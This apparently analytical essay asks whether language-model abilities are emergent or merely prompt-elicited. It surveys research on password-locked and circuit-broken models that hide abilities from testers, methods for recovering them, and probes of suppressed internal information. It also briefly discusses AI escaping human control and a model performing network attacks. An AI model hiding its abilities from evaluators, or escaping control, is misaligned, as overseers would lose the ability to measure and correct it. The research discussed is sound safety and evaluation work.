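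A real case that comes close to this is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers explicitly directed it to and gave it network access. According to AISI, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginners' cybersecurity tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic released the model only to a limited group that included Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could first find and fix weaknesses in their software.

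Mythos Preview does not fit neatly into either category. The same article reports that Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, and that its skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. So the developers trained the underlying skills deliberately, and the hacking ability was a by-product. AISI describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, so the ability was partly foreseeable. Whether it was emergent is debatable, but the answer does not change the risk to the owners of vulnerable networks.

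The University of Bath predicted in August 2024 that models would follow detailed prompts better as they grew but were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". Because Anthropic trained Mythos Preview in reasoning, the model does not show what growth alone would have done, but it does show why a forecast about growth alone is of limited use. The case refutes the idea that an ability must be unforecast and unprompted to be hazardous, though it does not establish an existential threat, because breaking into a network is far less serious than threatening humanity.

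Lu and colleagues cite *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) for the existential threat. That paper does mention capabilities that appear without anyone having programmed them, but most of its account of how people might lose control concerns the autonomous AI that companies are deliberately building, "systems that can pursue goals and act in the world". Malicious people could give such systems harmful goals, and well-meaning developers could do so by accident because training rewards rarely capture everything they want. Competition might also push companies and governments to hand decisions to AI and cut back on human checking. All of this could happen with abilities that developers had planned and forecast.

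### From GPT-3 to larger models

Lu and colleagues write on their project page that models hallucinate because they fall back on the most likely text when the prompt gives no clear context. GPT-4 also hallucinated and produced contradictory steps, so they expected their findings about GPT-3 to hold for it too.

This is a bit like concluding that a patient has flu because flu causes fever and the patient has a fever. The inference works only if nothing else could cause the fever. People can reason, yet they also misremember things, contradict themselves and give different answers when a question is reworded. Bonial and colleagues reject the comparison with human confabulation, arguing that models show no sign of agency and that a hallucination can always be traced to a statistically likely continuation. That may be a real difference in how the errors arise, but it doesn't show that a system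 that makes such errors can't reason.

Direct tests of an ability are more informative than symptoms such as hallucination. Bonial and colleagues cite an experiment with Blocksworld, a planning problem that involves rearranging coloured blocks into a given layout. People who were not experts found a plan for 78% of the problems, and GPT-4 did so for 35.6%. When the researchers replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words, without changing the structure of the problems, GPT-4's score fell to 0% without an example and 2% with one. This is good evidence that GPT-4 had no general skill at planning, and much better evidence than its hallucinations. But the first score also shows that a model that hallucinates could solve about a third of the problems in their familiar form.

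Hallucination mostly concerns how reliable a model is, and an unreliable model can still be dangerous. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is more than 99%. Repeated attempts are little help to someone who can't recognize a success, but an intruder trying to get into a computer usually can.

Bonial and colleagues note that "reasoning" models, which developers train to write out long chains of steps before answering, still hallucinate. By the 2024 paper's criterion, its findings would therefore also apply to those models, and to any later model that occasionally invented a fact, even if it were far more capable.

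### Context-directed extrapolation

After 2024, Tayyar Madabushi and his co-authors gave more weight to the training data. In January 2025, Bigoulaeva and colleagues proposed that this data limits instruction-tuned models just as it limits base models. In May 2025, Bonial and colleagues developed the idea into a general account called context-directed extrapolation. In this account, a model acquires a vast number of expectations, or "priors", about what goes with what from its training text. The examples or instructions in the prompt determine which priors are relevant, and the model extends those to the current case.

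Bonial and colleagues present this as a middle position between the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which merely produce the most likely next word, and the view that advanced reasoning emerges as models grow. They borrow a scale from education research that runs from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating, and they place language models no higher than understanding. On their definition, a student who can explain what a verb is and pick out familiar ones understands the idea, while a linguist who works out the parts of speech of an unknown language applies it.

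In the 2024 paper, Lu and colleagues denied that success with a prompt showed an inherent ability. Bonial and colleagues concede more, accepting that models have reasoning capabilities well beyond parroting and denying only that these amount to advanced human-like reasoning. But they kept the words "predictable" and "controllable", and in the abstract of the May 2025 version they reached a familiar conclusion, that "fears of uncontrollable emergence of agency are allayed".

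The paper's main argument for this is that models "will never gain 'agency' in the ICL setting", because the user's examples always limit what they do. That is true almost by definition if a user supplies every example and the model returns a single answer. But near its end, the same version excludes future methods and agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a task over many steps, from its account. One would look for agency in those systems, so the abstract's reassurance was about something the paper did not cover.

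The October 2026 version drops the reassurance from its abstract, though its body keeps the sentence about never gaining agency. It also limits its claims to text-only models and excludes agents and tool use. These changes are substantial and welcome, but they mean that the account no longer covers cases like Mythos Preview, which AISI tested with network access.

Within those limits, the account predicts that performance will fall when a familiar task takes an unfamiliar form, even if the logic stays the same, and that it will depend heavily on the context in the prompt. This follows from Bonial and colleagues' claim that a model goes wrong when its training data contains nothing relevant or when the prompt fails to direct it to the relevant data.

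Both predictions have decent evidence. The results on disguised Blocksworld problems fit the first, as do those on base-nine arithmetic, where models did better than chance but clearly worse than in base ten. The results of Niu and colleagues' copying task fit it particularly well, because copying a word doesn't require knowing it. Their models with at least 410 million parameters copied sequences of common words with 98.6% to 99.9% accuracy, but did worse with rarer pieces of text. Base models' need for examples supports the second prediction.

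A model would refute the account by solving a problem that it could not plausibly have memorised, using a generalisation that neither its training data nor the prompt had given it. Bonial and colleagues say that any test for the "apply" level must rule out both memory and context-guided extrapolation. This is hard to do because companies keep much of their training data confidential and every test needs a prompt, so a defender of the account can nearly always attribute a success to the training data or the prompt. Bonial and colleagues already count it as extrapolation when a model reads the definition of an invented verb and uses the verb correctly in new contexts. Unless they specify beforehand how far extrapolation can go, it is hard to see which success would count against the account.

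The account does not establish how far context-directed extrapolation can go, which is the important question for safety. Companies train their models on text that includes a great deal about malicious software, fraud and manipulation. A model that extended this material to a new target at a user's request would be doing context-directed extrapolation as Bonial and colleagues describe it.

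## Whether an ability that needs a prompt is a real ability

Soon after the preprint of Lu and colleagues' paper appeared in 2023, a critic in an online discussion accepted its findings but drew the opposite conclusion, that they were a reason to worry more and to expect powerful AI sooner. If most of a language model's surprising abilities come from in-context learning, the critic argued, then anyone who can write a good prompt can use them. The critic added that existing models might also have much stronger abilities that nobody had yet found the right prompt for, and that bringing these out would take little further training.

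One of the authors replied that the study addressed the fear that models can plan and reason independently of what their prompts require. It found no evidence that they can. The author agreed that the so-called emergent abilities depend on prompts, but said this means they are not really emergent, and that the same will be true of any abilities people discover later. The critic accepted that a model does nothing until somebody prompts it.

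So the author and the critic disagreed about very few facts. The author was thinking of what a model does by itself, and the critic of what people could get it to do. The author's point about later tasks follows only from the paper's definition of emergence, so it should not reassure the critic.

The critic was right that prompts make abilities easy to reach. Almost anyone can copy a prompt, while retraining a model takes data, computers and skill. But this does not show that many strong abilities remain undiscovered for lack of the right prompt. That depends on how thoroughly people have already searched, and only experiments on hidden abilities can settle it. The critic also conceded that prompting gives people a stronger means of control, though it gives the same means to AI systems that prompt one another.

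### Being able and being shown how

Lu and colleagues argue on their project page that a model's performance with in-context learning shows only what it can do "when explicitly shown what to do through instructions", not what it is "inherently capable of".

Lu and colleagues give the example of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. If training on many sentence pairs makes a model very good at this task, they accept that the model has "the computational capability to excel" at it. But they deny that this shows a general ability to reason, and they expect the model to do badly on logic problems.

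They are right, and people often make the mistake they warn against, for instance by assuming that a chatbot that passes a law exam can do a lawyer's job. A model can lack even the narrow ability that its test scores suggest. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe research on BERT, an early language model that scored highly on standard tests of natural language inference largely by following three simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

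But the analogy shows only that success at one task does not imply a general ability. Lu and colleagues grant that the model has the narrow ability, and even a very narrow ability can be dangerous. If a model could find flaws in only one widely used program, that program's users would still have good reason to worry.

The analogy also doesn't fit prompting well. Training on sentence pairs can give a model a new ability by changing its parameters. Five examples in a prompt don't change the parameters, so whatever enables the model to use those examples must already be in the model.

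In the October 2026 version of their paper, Bonial and colleagues distinguish "ability" from "task competence". They define ability as generalisation that holds up even when a test makes the model's training data useless or misleading. Task competence is how well a model performs in realistic settings, even if some of its success comes from familiar material. They recommend measuring ability with altered versions of tasks and task competence with standard test sets. This distinction is clearer than talk of inherent ability because it specifies what to measure.

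Whether a model can do a harmful task usually matters more than how it does it. A fraud victim loses the same amount of money whether the model that wrote the message understood persuasion or adapted thousands of old scams. Many harmful tasks are also familiar.

Ability in Bonial and colleagues' sense matters more when a harmful task has no close precedent, or when defenders change the conditions and the model has to adapt. A model trying to escape human control would probably face many such situations, so evidence against general ability is some reason to worry less about escape, though a much weaker reason to worry less about misuse.

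Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, doubt that the distinction between real and imitated reasoning matters so much. They argue that when a model imitates thinking out loud, tests its intermediate steps and corrects them, this is a form of reasoning, though a brittle one because the model lacks common sense and experience of the world. They would rather ask whether a model reasons at a human level than whether it reasons as humans do. They also warn that people who think of models as parrots may underestimate them and so be more vulnerable to the risks. One can accept this warning without accepting their definition of reasoning.

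### What philosophers mean by an ability

Linguists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what somebody does on a particular occasion. (Bonial and colleagues' "task competence" is confusingly close to what linguists call performance.) Harding and Sharadin illustrate the difference with Kevin, an imaginary expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may fail when he is distracted or the room is badly lit, but he still has his expertise when he does.

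A base model that fails a task without examples may have the ability but need the examples to use it, or it may lack the ability altogether. One cannot tell which from the failure alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court has the general ability to serve. She has the specific ability only when she is in a position to serve, such as at the service line with a racquet and ball. If a model already has the skill and needs only the right prompt, it has the general ability before the prompt, and the prompt gives it the specific one. The comparison fails if the prompt supplies the skill itself.

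The entry also distinguishes global abilities, which people can use in many circumstances, from local ones, which they can use in only a few. A player who can serve only on a good court with very little wind still has a local ability to serve. A model that succeeds only with carefully chosen wording seems to have a local ability too. Local abilities are less worrying if the right circumstances are rare, but a malicious user can create those circumstances for a language model by typing the prompt.

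Philosophers often reserve the word "ability" for agents. The entry does so, and it describes objects as having dispositions, such as a glass's disposition to break when struck. Someone who denies that language models are agents could then say that they have no abilities. This would make very little difference to their safety, because a model could still be disposed to do something dangerous when prompted, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody has struck it.

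The conditional analysis of ability holds that people are able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. It faces counterexamples in both directions. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses presumably still had the ability to make it. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets, who would take one if they chose to but is unable to make that choice.

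Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to AI. On their definition, a model is able to do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across instances of the task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. The background conditions include the prompt and the method of choosing each next word. When the output is directed at the task, they say the model is "trying", but they do not mean that it must have intentions.

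They propose testing whether a model is trying to do a task by changing its input. The output should change when the edit matters to the task and stay the same when it does not. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer, but it would still give 57 if the user changed 23 to 24, so it was not trying to add. A model that was adding would give a new answer after that change, but would give the same answer if the user only replaced the plus sign with the word "plus".

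The definition requires success in *some* set of conditions, so needing a prompt doesn't by itself disqualify an ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest that examples in a prompt, among other things, get a model to try the intended task. By contrast, asking the model to work step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries.

Their procedure for testing models excludes answers where the model was not trying. Applying it would change how one interprets the 2024 experiments. A base model that responds to a multiple-choice question by adding more options is not trying to answer it. GPT-3 was probably not trying in most of its responses on Implicatures either, where it scored far below chance when marked by hand.

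On Harding and Sharadin's account, some failures still show that a model lacks an ability. In the 2025 follow-up, the larger Llama 2 base model scored no better than chance at tracking shuffled objects, even with examples in the prompt. If its answers were genuine attempts and no other prompt helped, it lacked the ability.

The account has trouble with a model that has learned to refuse so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to try a harmful task. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, as with Lehrer's red sweets, but most people would say that it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the account could also require the model to have some reasonably likely course of action that would lead to success. They accept that the standard of reliability should depend on the ability. For hate speech, for example, people may be concerned if a model produces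 it in any situation at all.

They also separate what a model can do from what a person can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to write malicious software with help from a model that could not write it alone. Misuse depends on what the person and the model can do together, so it matters how much the person has to contribute.

### How much of the solution the prompt supplies

Bonial and colleagues discuss a logic puzzle from BIG-bench in which the model must say which of five books on a shelf is leftmost. The red book is to the right of the gray one, the black book is to the left of the blue one, the blue book is to the left of the gray one, and the purple book is second from the right. The order is black, blue, gray, purple, red, so the answer is black. A random guess would be right one time in five.

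Bonial and colleagues use the puzzle to illustrate what base models can do with examples in the prompt but cannot do without them. How much of the success belongs to the model depends on what the prompt adds to the clues and the question:

| Added to the prompt | What the user contributes | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, "black" | The whole solution | Copy a word |
| A full procedure for such puzzles | The method | Read the clues and carry out each step |
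| Five other puzzles with their answers | The type of task and the form of the answer | Find a method and carry it out |
| Nothing | Only the clues and the question | Work out what the user wants, find a method and carry it out |

If the prompt contains the answer, we can't infer from the model's success whether it can solve puzzles. Suppose the user swaps the words "black" and "blue" in the clues but leaves the supplied answer, "black", unchanged. The correct answer is now "blue", but a model that copies will still output "black". This is the same failure as in the example with the number 57.

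A user might give the model a full procedure, telling it to draw five spaces, put in any book with a fixed position, arrange the others in a chain, fill the remaining spaces and read off the first book. A model that solves new puzzles this way really can follow the procedure, though the user devised it.

But once an expert has written a procedure that works, other people can paste it into a prompt without understanding it. Harding and Sharadin suggest that anything evaluators keep the same across all tests of a model can count as part of the model. By that standard, a model that always comes with the procedure can solve these puzzles.

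If the prompt contains five solved examples but no method, most of the credit belongs to the model. Each answer is one of five colours, so there are only 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 possible combinations of five answers. The examples can distinguish between at most 3,125 methods of getting from the clues to a colour, and vastly more methods are possible. Most of the method must therefore come from the model's training. The user may not know a method, and could have copied the five puzzles and their answers from a book.

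Bonial and colleagues argue instead that "the human is doing the Apply process" by choosing examples that point out the relevant pattern, and that the model then needs only a basic understanding of that pattern. This argument fits their other example, in which every sum is one too high, better than it fits the puzzle about the books. In the sums example, the user makes up an unusual rule and the examples convey all of it, although the model still has to work out the rule and use it on new numbers. The examples in the book puzzle mostly show what sort of answer the user wants.

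A model could also answer correctly by using a shortcut. In this puzzle, the leftmost book happens to be the first one named in the first "to the left of" clue. A model that had picked up this pattern from the examples would answer "black" without working out the order. Putting the clue about the blue and gray books first would expose the shortcut, because it would give "blue" when the correct answer was still "black". So the model should get credit for working out the order only if it still answers correctly after changes like this.

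With no examples, the model also has to recognise the kind of task. If Lu and colleagues are right about implicit in-context learning, an instruction-tuned model supplies for itself what the five examples would have provided. The model then deserves more of the credit, because nobody chose examples for this prompt and one can no longer argue that the user applied the ability. Developers did train the model on other instructions, but the results of that training are now in its parameters.

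In other cases, there is a fairly simple way to check whether the skill comes from the model or from the person who wrote the prompt. If someone who could not solve the problem could still have written the prompt, and the same prompt works on many new problems, then the model is supplying the skill that person lacks. A model makes a malicious person more dangerous in roughly the same situation.

### Rewording and unfamiliar variants

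Lu and colleagues' strongest argument is that small changes of wording often make models fail. Harding and Sharadin's test supports it, since a model that is really doing a task should give the same answer after an irrelevant change.

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) count an ability as a capability only if the model's average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, is well above a baseline and survives small changes to the questions or prompts. But they call a capability "latent" if prompting or an intervention on the model's internal activity can bring it out, and "absent" only if the model would need training to acquire it. An ability that depends heavily on the prompt would therefore be latent rather than absent.

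A model's average success rate over prompts is useful to someone who wants a dependable assistant, but it can hide a danger. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task 90% of the time with one wording and 5% of the time with each of 19 others. Its average is only about 9%, but a malicious user who finds the effective wording will succeed 90% of the time.

Counterfactual tests make a larger change. They keep the structure of a familiar task but alter one of its usual assumptions, for example by using base nine instead of base ten for arithmetic. Bonial and colleagues report that scores also fell when the premises of an inference contradicted common sense. These drops are good evidence against a general ability. Someone who understands carrying in ordinary addition can adapt it to base nine, though most people would be slower and make more mistakes at first.

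They also cite a test in which the reader has to recognise and pinpoint a social blunder, such as a guest saying he dislikes apple pie without realising that the host has made one for dessert. Children aged nine to eleven scored 0.82 on average, while the best models, two versions of Flan-T5, scored 0.4. These models are old, but the result is a good reason not to infer social understanding from success on easier tests.

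Lower scores on unfamiliar versions of a task do not always show that a model was relying on memory, because the unfamiliar version may have been harder. *MemoReason* (2026) criticises earlier tests for comparing invented material with an unrelated factual test, or for rewriting passages in ways that could change the reasoning a question needed. It instead keeps the task the same and changes only how familiar the people and things in it are. This criticism gives reason to doubt the exact size of some reported drops, but it hardly explains all of them.

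Small models still had this weakness in 2025, when *Rethinking RL Evaluation* tested models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. When the questions contained rules that contradicted what the models had learned, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. The models tended to answer from what they had learned in training instead of applying the new rule.

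Results on formal logic were more mixed. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) compared ordinary problems with counterfactual versions that had the same logical structure. When prompted to reason step by step, three of the five models still did well on the counterfactual versions.

The best models of 2026 also have trouble with some counterfactual questions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) gave six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, open-ended scenarios in which they had to trace the consequences of a changed assumption. All six were far from perfect, though they did better on scientific and technical scenarios. This is weaker evidence that the models rely on memory than a drop in performance between two versions of the same problem would be, because long chains of consequences are hard to trace even when every assumption is true.

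On simple questions, the newest models are much less brittle. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants.

Occasional slips could account for most of that fall. If a model gets each question right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all four questions in a group right only about 89% of the time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and these are weak evidence about how models reason with text. Other models were much less consistent, however, and the largest gap between a model's best and its dependable performance was 80 percentage points. These questions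 were not counterfactual, so they are better evidence about brittleness than about general ability.

New mathematics comes close to the kind of success that Bonial and colleagues say would count against their account. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted progress, with computer-checked proofs, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A model cannot have memorised a result that nobody had found. It may still have combined known methods, and Bonial and colleagues' account does not cover models that use tools. But the claim that language models can understand what they have learned but cannot apply it is much harder to defend in late 2026 than it was in 2024.

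## Evidence of abilities that ordinary prompts do not show

To find out whether a model that fails a test lacks the ability, researchers need to try another way of bringing it out, such as an unusual prompt, a little more training or a direct change to the model's internal activity. Researchers call this elicitation if the model already had the ability.

### Small blue circles

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a period in training when a model had an ability that its normal input did not bring out. They studied small diffusion models, which generate images from a description, rather than language models. Each image was 32 pixels square and showed one circle, either red or blue and either large or small, and the description was a list of numbers that gave the circle's colour and size.

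The team trained the models on three of the four combinations: large red, large blue and small red. They then asked for the fourth, small blue. The models had never seen a small blue circle, so they could produce one only if they had learned to change colour and size independently. The team used a separate program, trained to recognise colours and sizes, to check the images.

The researchers saved copies of each model during training and tried three methods on them. The first used the normal description of a small blue circle. The second used an exaggerated description, with more blue and less red and green. The third changed the model's internal activity while it generated the image, by adding or subtracting the components that corresponded to a concept such as blue.

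At first none of these methods worked, and the models drew something like a combination they had already seen. If the training images differed more in size than in colour, for example, a request for a small blue circle tended to produce a small red one. After about 6,000 training steps, the exaggerated description and the intervention both began to produce small blue circles, consistently across five training runs. With the normal description, some runs took about 8,000 steps to reach nearly 100% accuracy, and the others never reached it.

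The early failures suggest that the intervention did not simply paint the circle blue, because an intervention that supplied the whole ability should have worked on the earlier copies too. Park and colleagues also took the component that processes the description from a fully trained model and put it into earlier copies of the same model. These hybrids began to succeed at about the same point in training as the other two methods. So in the last 2,000 steps, the model seems to have learned mainly how to connect the description to an ability it already had.

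The result also held for photographs of celebrities. The researchers tested whether a model could generate women with hats, a combination missing from its training data. Interventions on the model's internal activity produced women with hats from about 500,000 training steps onwards, while the normal input still mostly produced women without hats after two million steps.

This is good evidence that an ability can exist before normal input brings it out, but the setting is very simple. The models had to combine two familiar concepts, which is much simpler than planning an attack or deceiving someone. The researchers also knew exactly which ability to look for and which activity to add, which nobody would know for a dangerous ability they had not thought of. The exaggerated description worked as well as the intervention, so anyone who tried describing a few stronger blues would have found the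 ability without looking inside the model. Park and colleagues only hypothesize that generative models in general have such hidden abilities.

### BIG-bench and reasoning in steps

Park and colleagues give BIG-bench, the source of most of Lu and colleagues' tasks, as an example from language models. They write that models did poorly on several of its tasks until researchers prompted them to reason in steps, which led to "huge boosts on all tasks". The full history is more mixed than this account suggests.

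BIG-bench has more than 200 tasks. In 2022, researchers selected 23 on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater and called them BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023), models including GPT-3 and PaLM stayed below the human average when they had to answer directly. The researchers who chose the tasks then tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples that show the reasoning, so that the model writes out its own steps before it answers.

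This helped Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code, more than the other two models the group compared. But Codex owed its high average to large gains on algorithmic tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions. On tasks about ordinary language, it improved only modestly and sometimes got worse.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) suggests that chain-of-thought prompting helps most when the model is large, the problem takes several steps and the scaling curve is fairly flat. On a flat curve, larger models do hardly better than smaller ones when they answer directly. The curve therefore does not show that the larger model is much better at solving the problem in steps.

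Three of the nine tasks that davinci failed without examples in the 2024 study are in BIG-Bench Hard: Causal judgement, Logical deduction and Tracking shuffled objects. Lu and colleagues had the model complete a sentence with the answer, so it could not write out any reasoning first.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether worked examples teach a model how to reason by giving Codex examples with illogical reasoning but correct final answers. One example argued that "not not True" means "not True" because English does not permit multiple negatives. On average, Codex did almost as well with these examples as with valid ones, and better than when it answered directly. Even the original examples contained mistakes, including the claim that −61 × −3 is 123.

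Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the gains come from logical reasoning, which is fair. But Codex probably didn't learn the correct method from a prompt that contained an incorrect one. It probably learned the form of a worked answer from the examples and drew the rest from its training. However, writing out steps also gives a model more computation for each question, so Codex's success doesn't show that it could have answered without them.

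*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 the latest models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. Developers had improved the models as well as the prompts, so this rise is weaker evidence about hidden abilities than the results for Codex, where only the prompt changed. The low early scores did underestimate what the models could do. However, the later scores may make the models' reasoning look better than it is, because the tasks were less demanding than they had seemed. Thirteen of the 23 offer at most five possible answers, and in a task about geometric shapes, the answer is "triangle" whenever the drawing has three line commands.

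### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Researchers know of only a few natural cases in which ordinary prompts missed an ability, which makes such cases hard to study systematically. So in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities in models deliberately. They say a model *exhibits* an ability if it gives good answers to representative questions, and *possesses* it if it would do so with some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability, so they would allow one that asks a model to translate like a professional, but not one that includes a French–English dictionary.

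Researchers made password-locked models by training a capable model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it did not. One such model had 7 billion parameters and wrote good code with the password. Without it, the model wrote code like that of a 1-billion-parameter model, and a tester would have had no obvious reason to suspect it could do better. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password, mainly by fine-tuning, a short round of further training.

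On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on one good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. One example is far too little to teach a model to program, so the ability must have been there already. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a whole program. Fine-tuning on examples from one subject also recovered hidden performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

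Greenblatt and colleagues had less success when they lacked good examples. They tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. It recovered most of the performance on code, but did worse on mathematics when the model was imitating a very weak model. A model doing this hardly ever produces a correct solution, so there is almost nothing for the training to reward.

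In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) hid abilities more thoroughly. Their method was based on circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the internal activity behind an ability. They compared fine-tuning with prompting and steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. The table combines their results with the numbers of examples from Greenblatt and colleagues.

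| Method | Multiple-choice questions | Writing code |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Recovered the ability in both password-locked and circuit-broken models | Failed on the circuit-broken model |
| Steering | Failed | Failed on the circuit-broken model |
| Fine-tuning | Needed a few hundred examples for a password-locked model | Often needed one example for a password-locked model; the only method that worked on the circuit-broken one |

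Someone who tried only prompting and steering would have concluded that the circuit-broken model could not do the coding task. Steering failed here even though a similar intervention worked on the image models, so the failure of any single method is weak evidence that an ability is absent. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

These experiments prove that ordinary prompts can miss an ability a model has, but not how often this happens in models that nobody has trained to hide one. Natural cases may also be harder to uncover. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password is a simple switch, whereas a natural ability may depend on the context in much more complicated ways. They had also trained their models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability unusually easy to bring back. In a toy experiment, unlocking an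 ability in very small models took two to four times as much data if they had learned to hide it from the start of training rather than later. If a model's hidden ability exceeded that of any human expert, nobody could write the good examples on which fine-tuning works best.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) examined natural cases. An earlier automated search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model, falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues' own test prompts did not elicit the false claims. They then fine-tuned the model on each behaviour, but let the training change only a random 5% of a small set of added parameters. For the false claims, this had 64% of the effect of training the whole set, while for the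 other two behaviours it had no effect.

So ordinary prompts can miss behavior that nobody hid on purpose. But Kane and colleagues studied what models tend to do rather than what they can do. Any large language model can write an angry sentence or a false claim, so the method did not reveal a new skill.

### Information that does not reach the output

Researchers can also look for an ability by examining a model's internal activity. They usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the activity in one layer to predict something, such as whether a statement is true.

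Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic questions. Each asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and in half of them it did. The model answered "yes" every time, so it scored 50%. But a probe trained on the model's internal activations scored a random valid conclusion higher than a random invalid one 96% of the time, on argument structures that were not in the probe's training data.

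Most of this information was also in the model's output scores, which it gives to every possible next word before picking one. The gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" was larger for the valid conclusion than for the invalid one in 89% of comparisons, but "yes" always scored higher. When Villuri and colleagues subtracted the same number from every gap, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt also raised it to 81%, mostly by removing the general preference for "yes". The examples largely preserved the order in which the scores ranked the questions.

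This is unusually direct evidence of what examples in a prompt can do. The model's scores already separated valid from invalid arguments fairly well, so the examples here mostly did not teach it that distinction. The base version of the same model had a similar bias and answered "yes" to nearly everything, so a zero-shot test would have missed the information in its scores too. Not every model has this bias, since a base model with 4 billion parameters got 91% right without any correction.

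Some of the information had little to do with logic. A probe given only the conclusion reached 82%, because many of the invalid conclusions were implausible in themselves. When the invalid conclusions used the same words as valid ones but with the roles swapped, that probe fell to 59%, while a probe that was also given the premises reached 92%. So the model does seem to have used the premises.

In a second test, the same model had to say whether an ant would end up at a certain point after a series of moves on a grid, and it again answered "yes" every time. With four to six moves, a probe reached only 58%, so the model had hardly any of the information it needed. It had most of the information in the first test, yet its answers were the same.

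Studies of counting found larger gaps. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested base and instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on questions such as how many times "i" occurs in "distribution". The models did little better than guessing, and some answered "1" almost every time. Yet in most layers, probes read the correct count from activity at the end of the word with more than 80% accuracy. The last layers then made the correct answer less likely.

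Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often work out the count and then suppress it. The probes may also have done part of the counting. The researchers trained the probes on about a thousand words for each count, so a probe may have learned to combine information about letters that the model never combined. They did not test whether further training or a change to the model would make it answer correctly.

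Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested 205 models on long rows of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated between commas. Half of the measured counting limits were at or below 50 items, and the highest was 627. In six models whose internal activity they could examine, a signal in the early layers still rose with the true count past the limit, though more weakly, while the signal in the last layer fell.

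This is a rough signal that a row is longer, which is much less than a hidden ability to count further. No layer gave the exact count past the limit, and Dai and Fan found no prompt that raised the limit. When they changed the readable signal at the end of the prompt, the answer stayed the same, so the model was apparently not using it there.

*Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model could rank the right answer to a factual question above every wrong candidate and still fail to produce it in 1,000 attempts. Repeated sampling would therefore miss this knowledge. But recognising an answer is easier than producing it, and such a model would be of little use to a malicious person who had no candidate answers.

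Simple comparisons can also explain part of these gaps. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) used probes of models' internal activity to identify what a user's request required, such as outside information or an action in the world. The probes were right 92% to 95% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 54% to 69% of the time. However, classifiers that used only the text of the request were right 83% to 86% of the time. The probes and classifiers were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, whereas the models saw four examples. Much of the gap may therefore reflect the extra training, though the probes were still clearly more accurate than the text classifiers when the wording was misleading.

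### How much a failed test shows

A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if models with the ability would rarely fail it. To use invented numbers, suppose we initially think a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that a model without it fails the test 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail 60% of the time, a failure raises the probability that the ability is absent from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. If testers try harder and cut that 60% to 5%, a failure raises the probability to 95%.

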